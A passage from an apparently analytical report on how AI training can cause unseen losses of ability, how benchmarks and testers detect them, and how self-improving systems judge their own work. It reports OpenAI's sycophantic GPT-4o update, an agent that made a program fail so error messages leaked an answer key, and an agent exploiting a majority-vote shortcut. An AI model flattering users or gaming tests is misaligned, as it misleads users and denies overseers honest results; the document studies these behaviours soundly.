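Lai and colleagues describe this as empirically motivated, not proven, and two of their own results count against it. ReMax, another method they tested, compares one random attempt with the model's most likely answer, so it also skips a question when the two earn the same reward. Yet it caused a large loss on MMLU-Pro. They also removed in advance the questions the model never answered correctly. If those questions caused the forgetting, removing them should have reduced it, but the average loss on the seven tasks grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

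Nobody has yet fully explained why reinforcement learning protected other abilities in these models, so we can't tell which changes to the model or the training would remove the protection. This limits how far a laboratory can rely on it.

### Losses under reinforcement learning

ReMax lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 35.4% when the model worked through each question in steps. When the model answered directly, the score rose slightly, from 40.0% to 41.0%. Working in steps therefore raised the score by 7.5 points before training but lowered it by 5.6 points afterwards. The model seems to have kept its knowledge but become worse at using written reasoning. Its written reasoning may also have become harder to score. If scoring does not explain the drop, this result is the closest these experiments come to showing a loss of reasoning itself.

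In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning with rewards for reasoning alone. Its performance on a perception task fell by 7%, and it did worse than the original model after about 100 rounds of training. Published reasoning models built on the same family also tended to score below their originals on tests of perception and of coping with distorted images.

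A common safeguard is to penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour. Phan and colleagues point out that the training program calculates this penalty only on the training tasks. A model trained on mathematics problems can therefore stay close to its original behaviour on those problems and still change a great deal on photographs.

Mixing general material, including perception tasks, back into the training repaired the loss. The method tracks how fast each objective is improving and how much it fluctuates, and gives less weight to those that have settled. The objective for correct answer format, for instance, settled within about 50 steps. Performance ended 2% above the original model's instead of falling behind it. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a published model whose developers had rewarded several kinds of ability at once, also stayed close to its starting point.

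The repair worked because the researchers knew perception was at risk and had data for it. Mixing in general material might also protect related abilities, but it can't be relied on to protect an ability unlike anything in the mixture.

Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, report a more worrying pattern. They used reinforcement learning to train several models on one of three subjects (programming, mathematics or common sense) and tested them on the other two. The models' written reasoning first grew longer, then shortened, and scores on the untrained subjects fell once the shortening began. As training went on, the models also gave more correct answers while less of their reasoning was correct. Rewarding only final answers would permit this. But the paper is short, presents its results mostly as charts and names its models inconsistently, so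 the experiment needs repeating before others build on its results.

### What an unchanged average can hide

All these comparisons use average scores, which can miss losses within a test. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training. It may have answered the same 70 each time, or it may now get 15 of those wrong and 15 others right. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count these losses and gains separately, arguing that remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

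Some questions will change from right to wrong only because the model guessed, so they subtract an estimate of these:

losses expected from guessing = (share wrong before ÷ (options − 1)) × share wrong after

If the model gets 30% of four-option questions wrong each time, this gives 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. The model in the example would have lost 12 questions and gained 12.

This correction is probably too small. If 30 answers are wrong and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, it must be guessing on about 40 questions and getting 10 right by luck. If it guesses again on the same 40 after training, it will miss seven or eight of those 10 rather than three. The models also chose their words partly at random, so the same model would answer some questions differently if tested twice. The method therefore tends to overstate how much a model has forgotten.

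Even so, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after training, on 12 public benchmarks. Base models trained to reason gained a lot in mathematics and logic. They usually forgot little, though losses were moderate in general knowledge and large on questions about culture. Adding a small amount of reasoning training to a model that had already learned to follow instructions led to little gain or forgetting. Larger amounts had varied results. The OpenThinker models, which had broad training data, mostly did well, while models trained narrowly on code lost a lot and gained little.

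Individual answers showed that some of these scores fell because of how the models presented their answers, not because they had lost knowledge. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, where the scoring software couldn't reliably find them. Others gave the number instead of the letter when a question's lettered options were numbers. The low HaluEval score in the mathematics experiment may have a similar cause. HaluEval questions usually need only a yes or no, so 2.3 is far below the score expected from guessing.

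A customer whose software expects a letter still has a problem, but one that is much easier to fix than lost knowledge. Much of what researchers call forgetting may be this kind of problem.

Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they reported the two together. This doesn't contradict the controlled experiments, because the models Harmon and colleagues compared also differed in data, size and starting point. But it suggests that the very large losses in the controlled experiments are not typical of supervised fine-tuning as developers practise it. Those experiments used 47,000 mathematics problems, while teams that release a model for general use tend to choose broader data.

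### Declining to answer

Some real experiments closely resemble the invented case of the laboratory whose model got worse at noticing false assumptions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact. In one, a person asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. A model passes if it asks for the weight, says it can't tell or otherwise avoids a definite answer.

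Researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from. The reasoning versions declined to answer 24% less often on average, and the drop extended to mathematics and science, the subjects they had been trained on. When the researchers deleted necessary facts from ordinary word problems, the models often made them up and solved the problems anyway. Letting one of the models reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it became no better at declining to answer on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another.

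Both of these reasoning models had learned by imitation, so they provide no evidence about reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 models provide a better test because their developers released a version after each stage of post-training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. During that stage, the model became less willing to decline unanswerable questions, even though no change to its training data directly rewarded false confidence. The tests that had shown reinforcement learning to be harmless elsewhere contained few unanswerable questions.

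The usual scoring rule gives a reason to expect this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 of a point on average by guessing, so it should never decline. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c). The model should then decline below 50% if the penalty is 1 point, and below 75% if it is 3 points. Schools have long used negative marking for this reason. Under the usual rule, a loop that selects on scores favours a model that always guesses over an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know" when it doesn't know.

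Whether the models lost an ability is less clear. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the written reasoning often expressed doubt before the model gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so, and proposes a method that improves their behaviour. In AbstentionBench, adding an instruction that described when to decline made both kinds of model decline more often, without many more refusals of answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such an instruction gives models a real grasp of uncertainty. But if an instruction can recover much of the behaviour, the training can't have destroyed everything that produces it.

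The measurements have limits too. A small language model classified each answer as declining or not, and its labels matched people's judgments 88% of the time. The researchers also cut off the models' reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and forced an answer, which might have made a definite reply more likely. Neither limit seems likely to explain the whole difference, since the loss appeared on all the datasets.

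### Confidence, instructions and variety

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Training can improve accuracy while making calibration worse. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and claims to be 60% sure is calibrated on average. If training raises its accuracy to 75% and its stated confidence to 95%, its benchmark score rises but it becomes overconfident. Kirichenko and colleagues mention earlier work in which larger models were better at judging whether their own answers were correct, provided that researchers asked in the right way, and several studies in which models' statements of uncertainty were unreliable. None of this work isolates the effect of reasoning training, so models' reduced willingness to decline to answer is at most indirect evidence that their calibration has worsened.

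The evidence on instruction-following is more direct. IFEval tests whether a model meets requirements that a program can verify. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the score from 69.2 to 42.3, while reinforcement learning left it about the same. The request for the resignation email asked for a title in double angle brackets. A model that has learned from mathematics to reconsider at length has more chances to lose track of a detail like that. Harmon and colleagues also read models' answers and found weaker instruction-following in several specialised models.

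Variety is harder to see because most benchmarks record one answer per question. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. It solves two of them on average if it tries each once, and almost all ten if it tries each twenty times. After training, it solves five of the problems every time and the other five never. Its score on a single attempt has risen from 20% to 50%, but its score over twenty attempts has fallen from almost 100% to 50%. Phan and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that, after reinforcement learning, models did better on first attempts but solved fewer problems over many attempts and produced less varied solutions.

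The trained model in this example is better for a customer who wants one answer, but it may be worse for an automated research loop. Karpathy's agent, for instance, depended on occasional successes among many failures. A loop that improved its model's first attempts in this way could make the model less likely to find the next improvement.

### From small models to the frontier

In controlled mathematics experiments, Huan, Shi and their colleagues also tested models on tasks outside mathematics. They did not train for these tasks, so the tests can stand in for abilities that a laboratory doesn't measure. Reinforcement learning lowered 1 of 18 scores on these tests, while imitation of long solutions lowered 15 of 18. Some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. Even so, premise 4 is true of these models, because training that raised the measured score also lowered other abilities,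 sometimes by half or more. How often that happens clearly depends on the training method, and reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the progress in reasoning, did it less often.

The controlled experiments in that record used only models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen family. The agreement between studies is therefore less independent than it looks, because a weakness peculiar to Qwen could appear in all of them. Several of the base models also had obvious room to improve at answering test questions, unlike a frontier model.

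Increasing a model's size seems to reduce some losses of ability but not others. Harmon and colleagues generally found less forgetting in larger models, as one would expect if smaller models lacked capacity. But in AbstentionBench, increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to how well they declined to answer. A laboratory shouldn't rely on a larger model to restore a behaviour that its rewards discourage.

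Frontier laboratories also train models on many subjects together, so a collapse in an ordinary ability such as general knowledge is unlikely. Customers would notice it, and the standard benchmarks test for it. Losses are more plausible in qualities that a broad set of right-or-wrong questions doesn't measure, such as admitting ignorance or finding several different approaches.

There is little public evidence about such losses in current frontier models. Measuring one requires the same model before and after a stage of training, and companies rarely release both. Comparing one year's product with the next year's is a poor substitute because much else has changed. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly fails one question from a school arithmetic test, but people get that question wrong too, and nothing suggests that earlier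 models got it right. On SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that call for common sense, models' scores have risen close to the human average in about a year and a half. That counts against a general decline in common sense, although developers may now be training for questions like these.

Researchers found every loss described here by testing for it, which biases the evidence in two directions. The studies may overstate how common losses are, because researchers looking for damage may choose tests where they expect to find it, and a dramatic loss is easier to publish than a stable score. The studies also leave out losses in abilities nobody thought to test, so they can't be used to estimate how often those losses occur, however many models they cover.

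The repairs are encouraging but have the same limit, because in each case someone had already identified the fault. Mixed training data restored perception, and a written instruction restored some of the willingness to decline. OpenAI likewise withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 after people complained. A frontier laboratory can reasonably infer that reinforcement learning probably won't make a model broadly worse, but the lack of harm on standard tests is weak evidence about behaviour those tests don't reward. The laboratory can check this more directly than any outsider, because it has the versions from before and after each training stage and can give both of them questions that have no answer.

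## Whether a loss would be noticed

Premise 5, that a loss in an untested ability goes unseen, is false if taken literally, because people can notice a loss without a test. A lawyer who has used a model every day for a year may well notice when it starts to misread her contracts. It is harder to say whether anyone would notice before the laboratory releases the model or builds the next one from it.

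A few abilities can't be tested for now. Nobody can check a model's judgement about how a new law will work over fifty years, because the answers will come too late to be useful. More often, somebody could write a test but hasn't, as in the invented case of the laboratory and the false assumptions. A laboratory can also see a bad result and release the model anyway, and more tests wouldn't fix that.

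### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how the update passed review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

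Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style but didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

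OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published guidelines for the model discourage sycophancy. So the company had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease, and it relied on the metrics.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, after watching early use and its internal signals, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, about three days after the release began. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it finished about a day later, roughly five days after the release began. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

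OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give its testers' impressions more weight, and let some users try new versions early. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as hallucination (making things up) or unreliability, even if the A/B tests looked good. It already had some tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block launches.

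The episode counts against the strict form of premise 5, since nobody tested for the fault and people still found it within days. It supports a weaker form, because the formal checks before release missed it. But this fault was unusually easy to find because it appeared suddenly, in ordinary conversation, to a very large number of people. If the flattery had grown slightly with each of twenty updates, users would have had no sharp change to complain about.

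A loss in reasoning can be much harder to notice. Suppose a model gets worse at spotting false assumptions, and a customer asks it a question that rests on one. She is unlikely to catch the model's mistake, because she believes the assumption herself.

It's also doubtful that GPT-4o lost an ability. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensities, and sycophancy looks like a propensity. The model could presumably still have criticised a bad business plan if someone had told it to be harsh.

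Three days is quick for a company, but at five minutes a trial, an automated research loop like Karpathy's would run more than 800 trials in that time, with no users to complain. Each change it kept would build on the damaged version, so undoing the damage could mean discarding later improvements too.

### How many tasks it takes to see a loss

Suppose a loss affects 2% of task types, and a laboratory tests its model on 100 tasks drawn at random. Each task has a 98% chance of being unaffected, so the chance of missing the loss is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 149 tasks. These figures assume a random draw from every task that matters, which no benchmark designer can make. If the 100 tasks are really ten groups of ten near-identical ones, the chance of missing the loss rises to 0.98^10, or about 82%.

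Including an affected task isn't enough to reveal the loss, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time fails plenty of tasks anyway. The laboratory has to tell a real decline from bad luck. The number of tasks that each version must attempt is roughly

n = 2.8² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after. The 2.8 comes from two conventional choices. The laboratory accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its "power"). For a fall from 80% to 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 tasks for each version.

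| Test | Before | After | Tasks for each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each version | 80% | 75% | 1,090 |
| Same tasks for both, versions disagree on 10% | 80% | 75% | 310 |
| Nearly saturated test | 99% | 94% | 210 |
| Only the affected task types | 80% | 40% | 20 |
| All task types, 2% of them affected | 80% | 79.2% | 40,000 |

The last two rows describe the same loss. Success on the affected tasks has halved, but the average over all tasks has fallen by less than a point. To detect the loss, a laboratory needs about 20 tasks if it knows which kind are affected, and about 40,000 if it tracks only the average.

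Testing both versions on the same tasks helps because the same tasks tend to be hard for both, so much of the chance variation cancels out when their scores are compared. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend counting only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new version is wrong on clearly more than half of those, it has got worse.

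They tested this on compressed versions of open models, using suites of up to 25,282 questions. Storing some of one model's intermediate results at lower precision reduced its overall score by 0.79 percentage points, although its score on one of the six benchmarks rose slightly. The method identified this as a real decline and also detected a drop of about 0.3 points in a larger model. Rerunning an unchanged model altered 1.3% of the results, so a changed answer does not always mean the model has got worse.

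Training usually changes a model more than compression does. If the two versions disagreed on 20% of the tasks, the laboratory would need about 630 tasks, not 310.

To detect a loss confined to one ability, Kübler and colleagues propose taking the benchmark with the most significant drop and calculating how often chance alone would produce a drop at least as significant on any benchmark in the set. Without a correction like this, a laboratory that runs 50 independent tests for a decline, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. People who have investigated several false alarms may well ignore a real decline. Repeating any test that shows a decline, using new questions, would remove most of the false alarms with little extra work.

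### Tests at their ceiling and tests nobody runs

A saturated benchmark hides losses because a model can get much worse at hard problems and still answer the easy ones. Similarly, a high jumper whose best drops from two metres to one and a half will still clear a one-metre bar.

Saturated benchmarks are good at revealing a loss of ability that reaches easy problems, because a few failures stand out when a model almost never fails. Detecting a fall from 99% to 94% takes about a fifth as many tasks as detecting one from 80% to 75%. A laboratory that stops running a benchmark because every model scores 99% on it gives up a way to detect such a loss with relatively few tasks.

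Laboratories may also skip tests to save money. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its scores on others, with a median error of 3.93 points. This is useful for a rough comparison, but half the predictions are off by more than that, so a five-point loss would be hard to distinguish from ordinary error. The method also relies on patterns in other models' scores, so if a model had lost one ability and kept the rest, its predicted score for that ability would probably look normal.

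### Gaps in coverage

Burnell and colleagues say that good benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but that there are large gaps in coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The metacognition gap matters most here, since metacognition includes knowing when one doesn't know. They add that many of the good benchmarks are fully public, so models may have trained on the questions.

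Another approach is to compare benchmarks with the work people do. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, matches 29 benchmarks to a government list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Mercor counts a task as covered if a language model matched at least five benchmark questions to it. The benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%, across 208 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

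Mercor supplies human experts to AI laboratories and runs its own benchmarks, so it stands to gain if laboratories decide they need more tests. It acknowledges that its list of benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. It also left out saturated benchmarks and limited the number from any one field. The map can't include laboratories' private tests, only Mercor's own.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), who don't share Mercor's commercial interest, found a similar imbalance. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, they mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents onto the same government data. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They estimated that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management. The two studies are not fully independent,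 because Mercor based its matching method on theirs.

Benchmarks that leave out an occupation may still test the reasoning it requires. There may be no benchmark for the work of a court clerk, but she checks documents for inconsistencies, and a test for lawyers may cover that. When Wang and colleagues classified the tasks by skill instead of by field, the benchmarks covered 85.4% of the categories, compared with 56.5% by field. But most of the benchmarking effort went into getting information and working with computers, and very little into dealing with other people.

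So the 90% figure is a poor estimate of how much reasoning goes untested. A laboratory could use the maps to identify neglected kinds of work and write, say, twenty questions for each. That would be enough to detect a collapse in performance, but not a slight decline.

### How a held-out test wears out

A score on a properly held-out test is harder to inflate. Mercor has compared models on the public version of GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and on its own held-out extension.

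| Model | Public | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every score is lower on the held-out version, which may be harder. Fable 5's move from last to first is harder to explain by difficulty alone. The other models may have trained on material closer to the public tasks, or the held-out version may contain more of the tasks that Fable 5 does well.

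Keeping the questions secret doesn't preserve a test for ever, because a laboratory also learns from the scores. Suppose it makes 100 versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 80%, and tries each on the same 500 secret questions. Luck spreads the scores with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The best of 100 scores will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 84.5%. If the laboratory keeps that version, it will seem to have gained 4.5 points, but a test on 500 new questions would show no gain. Reusing the same questions can also hide a loss. If the true rate of all 100 versions had fallen to 76%, the best would still score about 81%.

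This calculation overstates the problem because it treats each version's luck as independent. Versions of one model get mostly the same questions right, so luck has less effect on which version scores best. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, gives this similarity between models as one reason heavy reuse has done less damage than statisticians would expect.

In practice, repeated testing on the same data has done less harm than theory suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly checked their progress against one held-out set and the organisers used another, only once, to settle the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, which here means tuning models to the first set's peculiarities.

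Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes a wider case for benchmarks. Statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, he writes, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. The benchmarks still worked, because the rankings of models held up when their scores did not. His main example is the photograph benchmark ImageNet. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of the same size but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the well-known ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

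An overused test can still help detect a loss of ability if it still ranks models correctly. A laboratory could give last year's model and this year's the same questions and trust the result about which did better, even if both scores were too high.

Hardt doesn't extend this confidence to language models. Their developers train them on different and mostly undisclosed material, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more tasks like those in the test. He compares such a model to a weak student who has crammed. In a ranking that combines many tasks, including a few weak models can also change the order of the strongest.

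His remedy for cramming is to train every model on the same practice material before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) achieves something similar without separate practice material, and brings the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together. The extra training might restore an ability that the released model has lost, so a laboratory looking for losses should also test the model as customers will receive it.

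Successive versions of one model may also be too close to rank reliably. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) ranks models on 899 questions. With a random half of the questions, the order of the top ten stayed nearly the same, and the leader stayed first in 94% of trials. But even the full set can't reliably separate models less than about two points apart, and the versions a laboratory is choosing between may be that close.

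### Fresh questions, real use and people's judgement

Regularly replacing the questions deals with both cramming and wear. *train test split* (2025) describes it as common practice outside universities to test on new data and add the old test data to the training material. *Position* (2025) recommends that tests of language models also exclude any question too similar to something in the training data.

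New questions make it harder to compare results over time, since the new set may be easier or harder than the last. The laboratory can avoid this by giving each new set to the old model as well. Even then, if both sets cover only algebra and coding, the laboratory can't tell from the results whether the new model has lost other abilities.

A random sample of customers' requests tests some of those abilities without anyone having to think of them first. If 2% of requests depend on a damaged ability, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 such requests. Both versions of the model could answer all 1,000, and experts could compare the answers without knowing which version produced which. Burnell and colleagues similarly want tests of how a system performs where it is used, alongside tests of separate abilities.

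The obstacle is marking, which can be expensive because real requests don't come with answers. In Scale AI's test of freelance projects, the median project took a person 11.5 hours. The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes judging the results as beyond current automated systems, so people do all of the marking.

Expert testers can find faults that nobody has thought to measure, as OpenAI's did. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thinks its biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over its testers. In hindsight that's right, but OpenAI doesn't mention how often its testers have had similar doubts about a version that turned out to be fine. If they object to every second release, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem.

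People are also bad at noticing slight declines. A tester who tries 30 tasks will see about six failures from a model that succeeds 80% of the time, and seven or eight from one that succeeds 75%. That difference is too small to notice by feel. Experts are more useful for spotting a new kind of mistake, and someone can then write a test with enough questions to measure how often it happens.

Feedback after release covers far more tasks than any tester could try, but it depends on customers recognising a bad answer and caring enough to complain. The users in OpenAI's A/B test, for example, liked the sycophantic model. Customers also stop asking for things that a model does badly. If lawyers find that it misreads leases and go back to reading leases themselves, the complaints will stop and leases will disappear from any sample of real use.

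## Whether a system can judge its own reasoning

### Meno's question

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that he doesn't know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how anyone can search for something without knowing what it is, and how Socrates would recognise it if he found it. A system that tries to improve its general reasoning without a definition of it seems to face the same problem.

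Socrates replies partly with a demonstration. He draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks an uneducated slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy suggests four feet, but that gives an area of sixteen, and he can see it's too big. He tries three feet, which gives nine. Socrates then draws a line from corner to corner, and the boy agrees that a square built on this line has an area of eight. He couldn't have found the answer alone or defined area, but he could count, so he recognised both the wrong answers and the right one.

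Socrates concludes that the boy's soul already knew geometry. A simpler explanation is that the boy had a test he could apply without knowing the answer. Similarly, a reader can check a proof line by line without a theory of reasoning. Nobody in the dialogue has a comparable test for virtue, so Meno's question is still a good one to ask about virtue. How well it applies to reasoning depends on how much of reasoning a system can check.

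### Producing an answer and checking it

Many problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. This difference lets a system learn from its occasional correct answers. If 10% of its attempts are right and its checker is always right, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one right answer in twenty attempts, which it can then train on.

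Most checkers make errors, and those errors matter more on harder problems. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If half the attempts are right, 95% of the accepted answers are right. That share falls to 68% when one attempt in ten is right, and to 16% when one in a hundred is. A system that trained on the accepted answers to problems this hard would be learning mostly from wrong answers.

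Some answers are harder to check than to give. Anyone can advise a company to expand into Brazil, but finding out whether the advice was good takes years.

The table orders kinds of reasoning roughly by how easily a system can get a verdict it can trust.

| Domain | Source of the verdict | Usual wait | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step against fixed rules | Seconds | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
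| Code with tests | The code runs and passes or fails | Seconds to hours | Faults outside the tests |
| Games | The rules determine who won | Minutes to hours | Anything outside the game |
| Forecasts | The event happens or doesn't | Days to years | Whether a right forecast was luck |
| Experiments | Measurements | Hours to years | Faulty instruments and chance |
| Strategy | The outcome, mixed with luck and other people's choices | Months to decades | What another strategy would have achieved |
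| Judgement | Other judges' opinions | Minutes to weeks | Errors that the judges share |

A verdict's independence matters as well as its speed. A verdict is independent if the system can't influence it and the judge doesn't make the same mistakes as the system. Forecasts are slow to verify but very independent, since no argument can change whether, for example, it rained. Opinions rank last, despite being quick, because a persuasive wrong answer can influence them.

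Tests for code are quick too, but an agent may be able to exploit them. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview of the field, describes an agent that built a program to fail so that the error messages would reveal the answer key, then read the answers and submitted them.

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents spent an hour building software for Quran recitation data, starting from an almost empty file. One paragraph telling them about a held-out test was enough to stop them memorising answers outright. The best software they built was about ten times better on held-out data than the hand-built software it replaced. The agents' software still differed in how well it coped with rare events, which a single score would not have revealed.

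*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research into hard-to-check questions could look convincing and still contain serious errors that both the people and the agents miss. The researchers would then be confident for no good reason, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

### Models as judges of their own work

A system that relies on its own judgement has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that it can. A model that gives every answer a 60% chance of being right may be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help it choose between answers.

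Self-improving systems provide indirect evidence about how well models predict their own success, because an agent normally tries changes it expects to help. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the series of changes that led to the best agent included two that lowered the score. The agents' expectations were therefore not reliable enough to replace testing. Human researchers also try many ideas that fail, so this doesn't show that models predict worse than people do.

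In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 both to write scientific papers and to review them. One of their AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The reviewers also disagreed widely. The most lenient accepted 86% of one AI writer's papers, and the strictest accepted 5%.

The higher acceptance rate might come from self-preference (a tendency to favour one's own work), or the AI-written papers might have been better. We can't tell which from these figures, because no human reviewed the AI-written papers.

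Their results on mathematical proofs show how much a system's own judge can affect its score. Three automated graders, one of them developed by the system itself, gave the system's best proof-writer an average of 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a program designed by people. Without the system's grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, so the system's lead came from its own grader. Both gaps are well within the margin of error, so the lead wasn't clear even with that grader included.

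A model can also train on its own judgements. For example, it can answer each question many times, treat the most common answer as correct and train towards it. This can work because the most common answer is often right. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an AI agent noticed this pattern in a set of mathematics problems and used it as a shortcut, which the researchers disqualified.

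Suppose that on each of 100 questions, a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time. On questions where that answer is wrong, the other 40% of its attempts are right. Training then makes the model give its most common answer every time.

| Questions where the most common answer is right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 54% | 70% | 60% → 100% |
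| 30 of 100 | 46% | 30% | 60% → 100% |

The model improves on the first set and gets worse on the second, but agreement among its attempts rises identically on both, so agreement can't show whether it is improving or getting worse. Training also stalls in both cases, because once all the attempts agree, there is no disagreement left to correct. Checking a few dozen answers against an independent source would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

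Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, gives a general condition for this kind of training to help. In simplified form, the expected gain from one step of training is

gain ≈ η × S − η² × N ÷ 2

where η is the size of the step, S is the strength of the useful signal, and N is the combined noise from producing answers and judging them. With S = 1 and N = 4, a step of 0.25 gains 0.125, a step of 0.5 gains nothing and a larger step does harm. So even a noisy judge can help if the steps are small enough.

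The formula assumes that the judge's errors average out to zero. That is doubtful when a model judges itself, because whatever led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. Smaller steps only make the model learn such mistakes more slowly. Iacob and colleagues mention earlier studies that found this kind of drift in models trained on their own judgments.

### What self-improving systems have achieved

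The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, giving an agent a new tool may help one model and hinder another. Their system uses a benchmark instead of a proof.

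The system starts with a simple coding agent built on a language model. The agent reads the record of its failures, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The system tests the new version and archives it if it can still edit code. Weaker versions stay available because later changes may build on them. The language model itself never changes, so all the gains come from the code around it.

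After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Choosing the best of many versions by their scores on those 50 tasks probably exaggerated the gain.

People had written both benchmarks, and the agent could not change them or the rules for choosing which version to modify next. Zhang and colleagues tested each winning agent on the benchmark it had not trained for. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent selected for Polyglot. The gain from the Polyglot run was much smaller on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. The improvements therefore carried over unevenly to other coding tasks, and nobody tested them on anything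 far from coding.

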